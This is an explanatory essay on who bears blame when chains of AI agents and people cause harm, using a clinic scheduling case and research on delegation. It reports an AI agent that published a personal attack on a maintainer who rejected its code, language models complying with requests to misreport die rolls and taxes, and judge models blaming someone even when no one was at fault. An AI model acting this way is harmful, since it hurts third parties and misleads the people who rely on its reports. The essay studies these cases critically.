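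The layout of a log also affects how accurately a model identifies the step that caused a failure. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, without adding any evidence, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 20.6% to 48.4%. The newer Claude Opus 5 gained only 2.4 points, perhaps because it could already work out the structure from the raw log.

### When there is no single culprit

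All of these scores count only one answer as right. But in the clinic example, any of several changes would have saved the appointment. The assistant could have repeated the manager's exact words, or the scheduling agent could have asked what "urgent" meant. Under the rule of taking the earliest decisive error, the assistant is at fault, although many people would sooner blame the agent that added the wrong definition. The rule is a convention for breaking ties, and using a different one would shift the blame to a different company.

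*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that several explanations of one failure can be valid at once, partly because people differ about what the agents should have done. It proposes that methods return a set of steps that could plausibly have caused the failure, with reasons for each. Qiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *VerifyMAS*, add that some errors, such as poor coordination between agents, show up only in the whole exchange. Their method first determines what kind of error occurred and then which agents were responsible, and it can name more than one.

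Du and Chen found joint causes far more often than they had expected. They gave school maths problems to a team with a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the solvers' answers, and a verifier. After they introduced faults, a solver and the aggregator jointly caused between 95% and 98% of the failures. This high share reflects how people assign checking duties as much as how agents fail, because Du and Chen had given the aggregator a duty that would have prevented most of the failures. When they kept the causes fixed and changed only the duties, the verdict on who was culpable changed in about 70% of cases.

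Du and Chen also simulated 300 accidents in which nobody was at fault. Language models acting as judges named a culprit every time, even though the prompt explicitly allowed them to answer "none". Du and Chen's own system blamed nobody, but they designed the benchmark around the kinds of causes it can represent, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform on real accidents. The judges' mistake is more worrying, because a clinic might well ask a chatbot to read its logs after an accident.

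### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* measures responsibility on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of treating it as a yes-or-no question. If an action was a cause of an outcome, its degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that action. If it was not a cause, the degree is 0. In an election won 6–5, each vote for the winner is decisive, so k = 0 and each of those voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so k = 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6.

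In a variant of the clinic case, the patient's record carries an "urgent" flag, and the scheduling agent and the triage agent each make their own list from the records. The booking software leaves an appointment in place only if both lists mark it as urgent. Each agent independently omits the flag from its list, and the receptionist approves the change as before.

Restoring the flag on either the scheduling agent's list or the triage agent's list alone would not help, because the other list would still lack it. So neither dropped flag is a decisive error by the definition used in automated attribution, although together they moved the appointment. Chockler and Halpern's measure works better here. Once the flag is restored on the triage agent's list, the outcome depends on the scheduling agent. That is one change, so k = 1 and the scheduling agent scores 1/2. The triage agent scores 1/2 by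 the same reasoning.

These scores can add up to more than 1. If the software had moved an appointment only when both lists lacked the flag, repairing either list would have prevented the move, so each agent would score 1.

The order of events can change the scores too. In an example that Chockler and Halpern discuss, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's would have. Suzy scores 1/2 and Billy scores 0, although both aimed equally well. Similarly, suppose the scheduling agent strips the flag before passing the record to a triage agent that ignores such flags anyway. The scheduling agent scores 1/2. The triage agent scores 0 because it never received a flag to ignore, but it still needs fixing.

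The degree of responsibility measures causal contribution, not whether anyone deserves blame. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which depends on what someone knew or should have known. If ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner and only one rifle holds live bullets, the marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Since none of them knows who has the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The degree of blame still leaves out people's intentions and the alternatives they had, which Chockler and Halpern consider necessary for moral judgement.

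Blaming every agent that causes harm would also invite manipulation. Du and Chen describe a malicious agent that issues a harmful command only when it sees a message from an innocent agent. That message becomes a genuine cause of the harm, with a score of 1. Their system therefore finds an agent culpable only if it also broke a duty.

The gap is clearest for the receptionist. In the variant with two dropped flags, her refusal would have kept the appointment whatever the agents had done. Her click therefore scores 1, twice as much as either agent's mistake, even though she had no way to judge the list.

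## Who is morally responsible when many agents and people each did a part?

If someone in the chain was careless, that person usually deserves some of the blame, however many agents came between the carelessness and the harm. If everyone took reasonable care, perhaps nobody deserves blame, though several people could still owe the patient an explanation and some form of repair. Philosophers disagree most about this second kind of case, which some see as a gap in our moral practices and others as an ordinary accident.

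The receptionist's click helped cause the harm, but most accounts of blame also require that people knew, or should have known, what they were doing, and that they had a real choice.

Two versions of the clinic case help test the arguments. In the careless version, the booking company had warned the manager that its software treats only same-day requests as urgent. She ignored the warning, gave her assistant agent a one-line instruction and never asked anyone with medical training to look at the result.

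In the careful version, she explained that "urgent" meant any patient who needed a doctor that week, and both software companies had tested their agents thoroughly. She also had a doctor check how the agents had sorted a random 40 of the 400 appointments, and the doctor found no mistakes. The receptionist approved the list because she knew about this check. But the agents had misjudged one patient in a way nobody had seen in testing, and the check had only a one-in-ten chance of including that patient.

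### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in 1980, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to call any one of them responsible. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if something they did or failed to do helped to cause it, and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion.
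2. In a large organisation, many people each contribute a little to an outcome.
3. Each of them can say that their own part was too small to matter, that they did not know what the others were doing, or that they had no choice.
4. So nobody is responsible for the outcome.

Thompson rejects this conclusion, but he also rejects getting around it by simply blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. He thinks the excuses in step 3 are often weaker than they look. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) gives the example of a massive oil spill. It may be impossible to name one person who caused the environmental damage, but much easier to name those who skipped the usual safety precautions when drilling the well. Ignorance is often a poor excuse too, because some kinds of mistake are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them.

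This works well for the careless version of the clinic case. Several people and agents contributed to the patient's harm, but only the manager ignored a warning about the word "urgent". She didn't need to foresee which agent would misread her, since such misunderstandings are common when one party passes a job to another. In the careful version, even if we describe what went wrong more specifically, we find no one who skipped a precaution.

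Delegation chains strengthen the excuse of ignorance, because people in them can know less about their own part in the outcome than Thompson's officials did. An official in a ministry usually has some idea which other offices will handle a file. But the clinic's manager may not know that the booking company uses another company's triage agent, and the triage company's staff may never have heard of the clinic.

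Thompson also concedes that some harm will be left over after everyone has received a fair share of the blame, because an organisation can do more damage than its members' individual wrongs add up to. This remainder may well be larger in a chain of agents, because software makes many of the choices that a clerk or a nurse would once have made and answered for.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from machines instead of organisations. He argues that an ordinary machine's operating manual determines who is responsible. The manual describes what the machine will do, which gives the operator control, and by using the machine as described she accepts responsibility for the results. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

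Matthias thinks that machines that learn break this arrangement:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns during use changes its own behaviour, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
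3. So neither has enough control to be responsible for what it does.
4. People will go on using such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
5. So there will be more and more harms for which it is unfair to hold anyone responsible.

One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will eventually minimize overall waiting time, but it could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait.

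The clinic's agents need not learn anything on the job, so step 2 does not strictly apply to them. But a chain can be unpredictable even when every agent in it stays the same, because each agent acts on messages its maker has never seen, sent by other companies' agents. Each company could supply an accurate manual for its own agent, but nobody has written one for the three agents together. If all three work as their manuals describe, no maker is at fault under Matthias's rule. The manager isn't clearly responsible under it either, because nobody gave her a description of the whole system.

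Chains also weaken control more directly. Matthias observes that people cannot supervise a machine that works too fast for them or has information they lack. Nobody could have supervised the 20 subagents that Kimi Code started within 11 seconds, and the receptionist lacked the medical records. He also notes that an agent may act out of its creator's sight, so the creator learns of a fault much later. This is roughly what happened with the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

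The argument is weakest where it moves from prediction to control. The manager cannot foresee which patient the agents will misjudge, but she can foresee that a job involving 400 patients may go wrong for one of them. That is usually enough to require precautions. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge because a machine's good average record does not guarantee against errors. But people rarely have such guarantees, even about other people's work, and they still have to take care. Matthias himself allows in a note that a lift company might be responsible for selling its lifts without a proper warning.

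### Four kinds of gap

Matthias was mainly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that AI can create at least four different gaps, and that even systems that don't learn can cause them. The clinic case could involve all four.

| Gap | What is missing | In the clinic case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame for the harm | Nobody clearly deserves blame in the careful version |
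| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions and reasons to each other | The manager cannot tell the patient why the appointment moved |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their decisions to the public | If the clinic is public, the reasons may lie inside two private companies |
| Active responsibility | People's awareness of their duty to prevent harm, and the ability and motivation to act on it | Staff at each company may see the handovers as someone else's job |

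In the careless version there is no culpability gap, because the manager deserves blame. The other gaps can remain. She can admit that she ignored a warning, but that doesn't tell the patient what the triage agent did with the medical record or whether it opened the record. Better logs would help her explain, but they would not make anyone feel responsible for preventing the next mistake. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, goes further and argues that AI creates gaps in accountability and active responsibility but no culpability gap.

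Someone can be responsible for an agent's actions and still avoid having to explain them. Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026) describes a real case in which Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains a programming library, turned down a code contribution from an OpenClaw agent. The agent then researched him and published a personal attack on its blog. The person responsible for the agent later contacted Shambaugh anonymously, so he could hardly demand a public explanation from them.

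There is also some evidence for the gap in active responsibility. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers, who often thought that the questions in responsible-AI guidelines were outside their power, ability or responsibility to address. The engineers were building products from software modules that many people had worked on, much as the booking company builds on another company's triage agent. So few interviews cannot show how common this attitude is, but if engineers at two such companies share it, both companies could fail to take responsibility for a patient.

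### Blame for choosing to delegate

Many critics of Matthias reply that people control whether to use an unpredictable system, even if they cannot control everything it does. Drunk drivers deserve blame for crashes they were too drunk to avoid, because they chose to drink and then drive. Similarly, someone deserves blame for what follows if she hands a dangerous job to an agent she has good reason to distrust. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, in *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023), call such blame indirect and argue that it can fall on designers, manufacturers and regulators.

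How much judgement and control the person keeps also matters. Mühlhoff's *From delegation to moral abdication* (2026) classifies uses of language models by how much judgement and control over knowledge the user retains. A manager who decides which cases count as urgent and has the agents apply her rule has delegated a task. If she lets the agents decide what "urgent" means, she has also given up a moral judgement about which patients may wait, perhaps without noticing.

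This reply answers the careless version, at least for the manager, but works less well against the careful one. Every delegation carries some risk, and if any foreseeable risk were enough for blame, the manager would also be to blame for giving the job to a competent temporary worker who made a rare mistake. She deserves blame only if the risk was unreasonable, either because the agents were too unreliable or because she could easily have done more to check them.

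Luck also complicates the reply. Suppose the manager of another clinic ignores the same warning, but none of her patients needs a doctor that week. She was just as careless. The choice to delegate explains why both managers deserve blame for taking a risk, but it is harder to explain why only one should also answer for a patient's suffering. This puzzle is much older than AI and also arises with drunk drivers who get home safely.

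### A gap or an accident?

Several philosophers think a failure that is no one's fault is not especially troubling if everyone involved took reasonable care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument of this kind by Simpson and Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and that people accept this as long as the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would likewise accept blameless failures of AI if the technology lowers the overall risk, keeps the risk to each person as small as possible, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible.

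Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), argues that those who worry about responsibility gaps need to say more precisely when such gaps occur and explain why they would be bad. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), denies that there is a gap. He argues that once people distinguish different forms of responsibility, they can go on holding each other responsible when technology is involved.

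Hindriks and Veluwenkamp argue that a harm is either blameless or one for which someone deserves indirect blame, so there is no gap in responsibility. They think the real problem is a "control gap", which exists when a machine controls its own behaviour too poorly to keep the risk morally acceptable. In the clinic, this view would shift attention from finding a culprit to how many urgent patients the three agents miss and whether anyone should be using them for this job.

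The main difficulty is deciding what counts as reasonable care. Engineers have long experience with bridges and settled standards for building them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some blameless harms are unavoidable, but they think Simpson and Müller come close to assuming what they need to prove. People disagree about whether AI can have standards like those for bridges.

The careful version depends on this question because it treats a check of 40 appointments as reasonable. A doctor might insist that someone qualified look at all 400. If the doctor is right, the manager was careless after all. But Matthias argued that if a human expert could check everything a machine does, there would be little point in having the machine. A clinic could compromise by having a nurse check every patient with a serious condition, but there is no settled standard yet for whether that is enough.

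Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also worry that designers and managers will have less reason to prevent harm if they can regularly avoid blame with a good excuse. That seems right, but people also respond to legal liability and the loss of customers, both of which can happen even when no one deserves blame.

### Responsibility without fault

People often accept responsibility for harms that were not their fault. If a toddler breaks a neighbour's vase, the parents will usually apologise and offer to pay because they are the parents, even if they were watching the child properly. In the careful version, the clinic's manager might similarly take responsibility by telling the patient what happened, arranging treatment and making sure the clinic changes its procedures.

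Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, propose "shared responsibilization" as a solution for medicine. The people and organisations involved would voluntarily take on some responsibility for harms they are not strictly to blame for. This suits a clinic, where staff already have duties to patients. It is less clear why the triage company, which has no relationship with the patient, would volunteer.

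Luciano Floridi's *Faultless Responsibility* (2016) deals with harms that arise from many actions, none of which is wrong in itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* sets out his method as a series of steps. The first is to identify the harm and the network of people and machines that caused it. Every member of the network then receives full responsibility by default, whatever they intended and whether or not they volunteer for it. They must change how they act until the network produces acceptable results.

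This method suits the careful version better than a search for someone to blame, because the aim is to prevent another harm. The manager could no longer blame the triage agent, and the triage company could no longer use having met its specification as an excuse. But the receptionist is also part of the network, so she would be fully responsible by default. Floridi allows exceptions, and she should be one. In the careless version, the method also needs a separate account of fault, because otherwise the manager who ignored a warning would be just as responsible as everyone who did their job properly.

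Floridi has since described a different danger, "responsibility evaporation", in which everyone is responsible but each person's share is too small to have any effect (Floridi, 2025, summarised in Giessler, *AI Agents & Autonomous Action*, 2026). The user wanted the goal but not the harm, the operator set up the agent but did not choose the action, and the developer built the system but did not intend this behaviour. If everyone can point to someone with a slightly larger share, holding everyone fully responsible may in practice create an obligation that nobody acts on.

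SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a framework from the journal *Digital Society* that applies a similar idea to chains of agents. The framework calls the problem a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility is gradually lost as work moves from one step to the next.

Responsibility need not shrink at each level the way control does in Williamson's model of hierarchies, so the image of draining is useful but can mislead. Responsibility isn't a fixed amount for people to divide among themselves. Two people who plan a burglary together, for example, can each be fully to blame. A longer chain reduces someone's responsibility only if it takes away knowledge or control that they would otherwise have had. The careless manager had already received the warning, so she is as much to blame with thirty agents in the chain as with three. The cascade better describes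 the careful version, where each handover leaves the people involved knowing a little less about what will happen to the patients.

### Companies as responsible parties

Another option is to hold the clinic or one of the software companies responsible, as well as its employees. A company can have its own procedures for gathering information and making decisions, and those procedures can be bad even if every employee follows them. If the booking company connected its scheduling agent to a triage agent without testing the two together, the company may deserve blame for a decision that no single employee made. Companies can also pay compensation and change how they operate, which an individual employee often cannot do.

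Thompson accepts that organisations can be responsible but objects to holding only them responsible. Their members still bear many of the consequences, and all are equally blamed or excused, whatever they did. In the careless version, blaming only the clinic would treat the manager and the receptionist alike. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) proposes a middle course for organisations that run many agents, in which someone is responsible for a whole batch of decisions or a whole system instead of each decision separately.

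A delegation chain that crosses company boundaries isn't an organisation. The clinic, the booking company and the triage company have no common management or shared procedure for making decisions. Each can be responsible for its own conduct, but if they all behaved reasonably and the harm came from the way their agents interacted, there is no larger group to take responsibility for it.

### Could the agents themselves be responsible?

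Most authors think AI agents are not themselves morally responsible. An agent can produce the words of an apology, but there is little reason to think it understands what the patient lost or regrets its part in it. Punishing it would achieve nothing more than correcting or replacing it would. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) argues that it is appropriate to view AI systems with detachment instead of resentment, roughly as one would view a car that breaks down. It concludes that AI systems therefore do not undermine people's practice of holding each other responsible.

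Companies are held responsible even though they have no feelings, so a lack of feeling cannot be the whole reason for excusing agents. The difference may be that a company acts through people who can understand a complaint, and that it has money and a reputation to lose. Current agents have neither staff nor property of their own, so any compensation or change of conduct has to come from the people and companies behind them.

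Treating agents as decision makers also carries a practical risk. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore warned that talk of agents "deciding" makes it easier for companies and governments to avoid responsibility. He was one of 29 experts who responded when *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked in September 2026 whether "responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail". SmarterArticles reports that 72% of them agreed.

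Mälardalen University's *Should AI and Humans Share Responsibility?* presents Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic's minority view that there isn't always one responsible person and that AI systems must share accountability. Floridi's method also includes machines in the network. These views are easiest to accept if they mean that people should examine the agents, correct them and, if necessary, withdraw them. The triage agent in the careful version needs correcting, but it can't owe the patient anything, so holding it responsible in this sense doesn't change the humans' duties.

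### After a blameless failure

In the careful version, the clinic and both companies have an excuse only the first time, because nobody had seen the agents make this mistake before. After that, they can know about it. If they run the same chain during next year's closure without fixing it, and another patient is harmed, they will have been careless. How long a culpability gap lasts therefore depends on whether anyone learns from the failure.

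Thompson proposes that an independent investigation first separate individual mistakes from faults in the way the organisation works. The organisation should then appoint named people to watch for those faults and correct them. If they neglect this duty, they can be blamed for the next harm, even if many other people contributed to it. Thompson admits the irony of solving the problem of many hands by adding more people, but these people would have clearly defined duties.

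The investigation is useful only if it identifies who failed to do what. Thompson criticises the 9/11 Commission for deliberately avoiding individual blame. Its report stated that "information was not shared" without saying who had failed to share it, so nobody could tell which jobs needed redesigning. A report on the clinic that blamed "a communication failure between systems" would have the same defect.

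The clinic could appoint a doctor to oversee how its staff use agents. But this doctor would have no power over the booking company's choice of triage agent, and might not learn when the company switched agents. Someone would need authority over the handovers between the companies, but nobody in the clinic's chain has that authority.

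## Does acting through agents change how people behave and whom they blame?

In experiments, people tend to be more willing to hurt others or cheat when someone or something else carries out the act, and onlookers tend to blame them less. With AI, people who can set a goal cheat far more than people who must spell out how to cheat, and onlookers also blame the goal-setters less. Almost all of this evidence comes from low-stakes chains with one intermediary, so it can only suggest what happens in longer chains.

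### Passing on an order to hurt someone

The oldest evidence comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which the volunteers did not know were fake. *Only giving orders*, a study of how people experience giving and receiving commands, reports that obedience rose from 65% to 92.5% when volunteers watched someone else give the shock instead of giving it themselves. The size of that gap is uncertain because each version of the experiment had few volunteers. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 versions with 740 people and found that 43.6% obeyed to the end, with large differences between versions.

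In an Australian version of Milgram's obedience experiment, Kilham and Mann (1974) split the volunteer's job between a "transmitter", who passed on the order, and an "executant", who gave the shock. Of the 50 executants, 28% obeyed to the end (40% of the men and 16% of the women). *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (Blass, 1999) lists this as the lowest rate for any standard version of the experiment. According to earlier experiments cited in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), people who pass on such orders obey more often than those who carry them out.

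Giving the orders can also make it easier to continue harming someone. Blass describes an unpublished 1982 study by Shelton, in which 24 people read a detailed summary of Milgram's work and then took the experimenter's role. They knew that the person receiving the shocks was an actor, but not that the person giving them was an actor too. That second actor grew anxious, came close to tears and pleaded to stop. Although they had just read about the danger of obedience, 22 of the 24 participants ordered the shocks to continue up to the maximum of 450 volts.

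One possible reason is that people feel less when they are further from the victim. Caspar and colleagues paid participants a little for each real, mildly painful shock a victim received. Participants either decided for themselves whether to order a shock or passed on the experimenter's order, and another person or a simple robot pressed the button. Brain scans of 23 participants showed that activity in regions linked to empathy was equally low in both roles, and lower than in people from an earlier study who had pressed the button themselves. In a second study, one measure of brain activity showed a stronger response to the victim's pain when the robot pressed the button than when a person did. People may therefore find it harder to share responsibility with a simple machine than with another person. This may not apply to AI agents, because they often choose how to carry out a request, while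 this robot could only do as it was told.

### Handing over an unfair choice

Economists have measured blame by letting people pay to punish each other. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) divided students in Zurich into groups of four. Player A could split 20 points fairly, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for A and B and 1 each for the other two. A could also leave the choice to B. One of the two remaining players could then give up a point to take up to 7 points from the others. The main version had 144 students. Other versions let A delegate to a die or did not let A choose the unfair split directly.

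| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from A | Points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A delegated and B chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A could only be fair or delegate, and B chose it | 1.53 | 2.85 |
| A delegated to a die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating moved most of the punishment from A to B, and the A players seemed to anticipate this. Only 17% of them delegated when nobody could punish, compared with 56% when punishment was possible. Delegating was also their most profitable choice, with an expected 5.93 points against 4.80 for being fair and 4.73 for being unfair directly. When students played ten rounds, the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second. The players who lost out kept sparing A even as they gained experience.

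Bartling and Fischbacher propose that people punish players according to their responsibility, measured as each player's share of the rise in the probability of the unfair outcome. In the main version, 17% of A's chose the unfair split, 56% delegated, and about 40% of the B's who got to choose were unfair. The probability of an unfair split before anyone acted was 0.17 + 0.56 × 0.40, or about 0.39. Delegating raised it to 0.40, and B's unfair choice raised it to 1. B therefore bears about 99% of the responsibility by this measure. The punishers assigned about a quarter of their points to A, so they punished delegators more than the measure suggests. This test is rough because the measure depends on what the punishers expected others to do.

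This way of counting gives the clinic's receptionist a lower score than Chockler and Halpern's, which gave her click the maximum. If she approves 98% of the lists she sees, a bad list already has a 98% chance of going through before she looks at it, so her click adds only two percentage points.

The measure assigns no responsibility to chance, so a player who delegates to a die bears all of it. The students partly agreed. They took more than twice as many points from A after an unfair die roll as after an unfair choice by B. Whether delegating to an AI agent shields the delegator from blame may therefore depend on whether people see the agent as more like another player or a die.

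### Cheating through a machine

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave people a chance to lie for small amounts of money. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point reported, so they could earn the most by reporting a six each time. In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it.

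| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They told the program what to report for each number | About 75% |
| They chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were nearly the same. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has to admit to lying, while turning a dial towards profit lets them leave the lying to the program and avoid thinking about it.

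The 15% figure probably overstates the effect of setting a goal. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people who picked a position at random would have been "honest" 14% of the time. The researchers found the same pattern when they changed the dial's labels and when they measured the size of the lies, but people may still be drawn to the middle positions on a dial.

The results were milder for typed requests, which is how most delegation chains start. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked for some cheating in about 25% of the instructions, by their own account. They did not clearly ask for more cheating from an AI than from a person. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, participants aimed to declare 83% of the income on average when instructing an AI and 85% when instructing a person.

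The larger difference was in how often people and language models complied. People told to cheat fully did so only about 25% to 40% of the time, even though they lost money by refusing. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) complied about 95% of the time in the die game and 60% in the tax game. The rates for these older models are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, but the experiment does show that replacing a person in the middle of a chain with software can remove a chance for someone to refuse. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's instruction. In a chain, each agent would also have to pass the ban on.

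Delegating to a machine can also make people less selfish, as *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found in a game where a group must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. Players in that game stood to lose if everyone was selfish, whereas in the die game players earned more by lying.

The clinic's manager had no reason to cheat, but suppose the owner had promised her a bonus for keeping the number of patients seen that week low. She would be unlikely to tell the receptionist to send urgent patients away, but she might tell an agent to "keep bookings to a minimum" and not ask how it did so.

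### Whom people blame when an AI is involved

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and the United States to judge stories in which someone hacks bank accounts. The stories varied in who gave the instruction and who did the hacking. Participants rated the blame of each from 0 to 100. The ratings below come from two studies with about 160 people each.

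| Story | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A person tells an AI to make money by hacking, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| A person tells an AI to make money, and it hacks accounts | 50 | 74 |
| An AI sets its own goal and hacks accounts | 49 | 73 |
| An AI tells a person to make money by hacking, and the person does | 87 | 57 |
| An AI tells a person to make money, and the person hacks accounts | 94 | 26 |

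Participants blamed users who asked only for money much less than those who asked for hacking. Given this result and the die experiments, vague goals are attractive for a bad reason, because they make cheating easier and reduce the blame for it. Participants also held people to a stricter standard than machines. An AI that hacked accounts on explicit orders got a blame rating of 47, while a person who did the same on an AI's orders got 87.

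In another study, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer, a company that had either ignored or skipped security tests. Participants treated the developer as a major cause of the harm, even though it was far removed from the hacking. Ratings of the user fell, especially when the user had asked only for money, while ratings of the AI barely changed.

The study closest to a delegation chain divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, dividing the AI lowered blame for the user from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing different. Blame was 70 for the language model and 79 for the tool. When the user had asked for hacking, blame for the user stayed high, at 93, despite the added step.

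If this holds more widely, which is far from certain, longer chains will protect people from blame when they give vague instructions but not when they openly ask for harm. The comparison is between separate groups recruited for different studies, with average ages of about 45 and 38. The stories describe a crime in which every step is known, whereas a real patient may never learn how many agents handled an appointment. None of the stories included someone like the receptionist, who approves an AI's work without knowing that anything is wrong.

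### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the receptionist's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, with unreliable readings and little practice at it. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. He made a serious mistake, but Elish objects to explanations that stop there. The designers had built a system that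 did nearly all the flying and handed control back when flying was especially difficult.

The crumple zone also appears in laboratory experiments. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) extended the Zurich experiment by limiting the intermediary to a choice between two unfair outcomes. People still punished the intermediary more, and the first player less, than when the first player had chosen an unfair outcome directly. Blame did not shift this way when the intermediary could only start a random draw. A choice that could not prevent an unfair outcome was therefore enough to attract blame, and the receptionist's "approve" button may work in much the same way.

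Elish's cases show that the nearest person can take the blame, but not how often this happens. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's studies readily blamed an AI and its developer when the story mentioned them. The danger to the nearest person is probably greatest when the public hears about the person who took the final step and little about the system that set it up.

### Workers who explain an AI's decisions

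People can also blame someone who had no choice. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers at their workplaces for about 90 minutes each. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in management, and all had used a decision-support system for at least three months.

The doctors mostly used AI as an assistant. They could reject its suggestions, and they expected to answer for the final decision. In finance, automated systems approved or refused loans, and bank staff had to explain the result to customers. Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record". A loan officer described having little more to say than "Uh, I don't know man, I'm sorry" to two friends in very similar situations when one was approved and the other refused.

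Two bankers thought the system had unfairly judged bankruptcies caused by medical costs or natural disasters. They had few ways to add information about these causes or change the result. Staff wanted reasons they could pass on to customers, including what a customer could change to get a different answer. An explanation written for the bank's software team would not have given them that.

In the management group, the system's output became the default. A recruiting director said that once the AI had made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." Similarly, a worker at an approval step in a chain may have the right to say no but find that only a refusal requires justification. The clinic's receptionist has the same formal power as a doctor to reject the AI's suggestion, but she knows about as much as the loan officer does.

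Lee and colleagues call the underlying problem "accountability-authority asymmetry", where workers answer for outcomes that the AI system partly or wholly decided. Sixteen interviews can show that this happens and what it is like, but not how common it is. The AI's three roles also largely matched the three industries, so the differences could come from working in banking or medicine rather than from the AI's role. The researchers did not interview the managers who chose the systems or the customers. The systems they studied were not chains of agents, and some may have followed fixed rules.

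In a larger field study described by SmarterArticles, Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić spent several years studying banking, recruitment and biotechnology. They too found that employers expected workers to defend AI decisions the workers had not made. When workers no longer learned anything from the people they explained the decisions to, having to explain often turned into pressure to go along with the AI.

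Customers may also direct their anger at whoever explains a decision. Garofalo and Rott, in *Shifting blame*, ran an experiment in which a decision maker divided some money and either the decision maker or a spokesperson announced the split. When blame could plausibly shift, recipients punished both of them more often and more heavily if the spokesperson announced an unfair split. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespeople delivered the news. Handing over the announcement therefore increased punishment of the decision maker, unlike handing over the choice itself.

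### Should every decision have a named person?

Many organisations respond to these problems by naming one person accountable for each decision. According to SmarterArticles, the September 2026 article on the *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group panel recommends this because regulators, courts and boards need someone to hold responsible. The article also recommends governing the whole system, including the developers who built it and the company that uses it. SmarterArticles sees a conflict between the two recommendations, because a company can name one person much more easily than it can hold a whole network of suppliers accountable.

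The panel's vote does not settle the matter, because someone can object to treating agents as autonomous decision makers without wanting one person named as responsible for every decision. Amit Shah, who runs Instalily.ai, described the phrase "autonomous decision maker" as "blame laundering with better vocabulary". But a company can also shift blame unfairly by naming an employee who had no real control.

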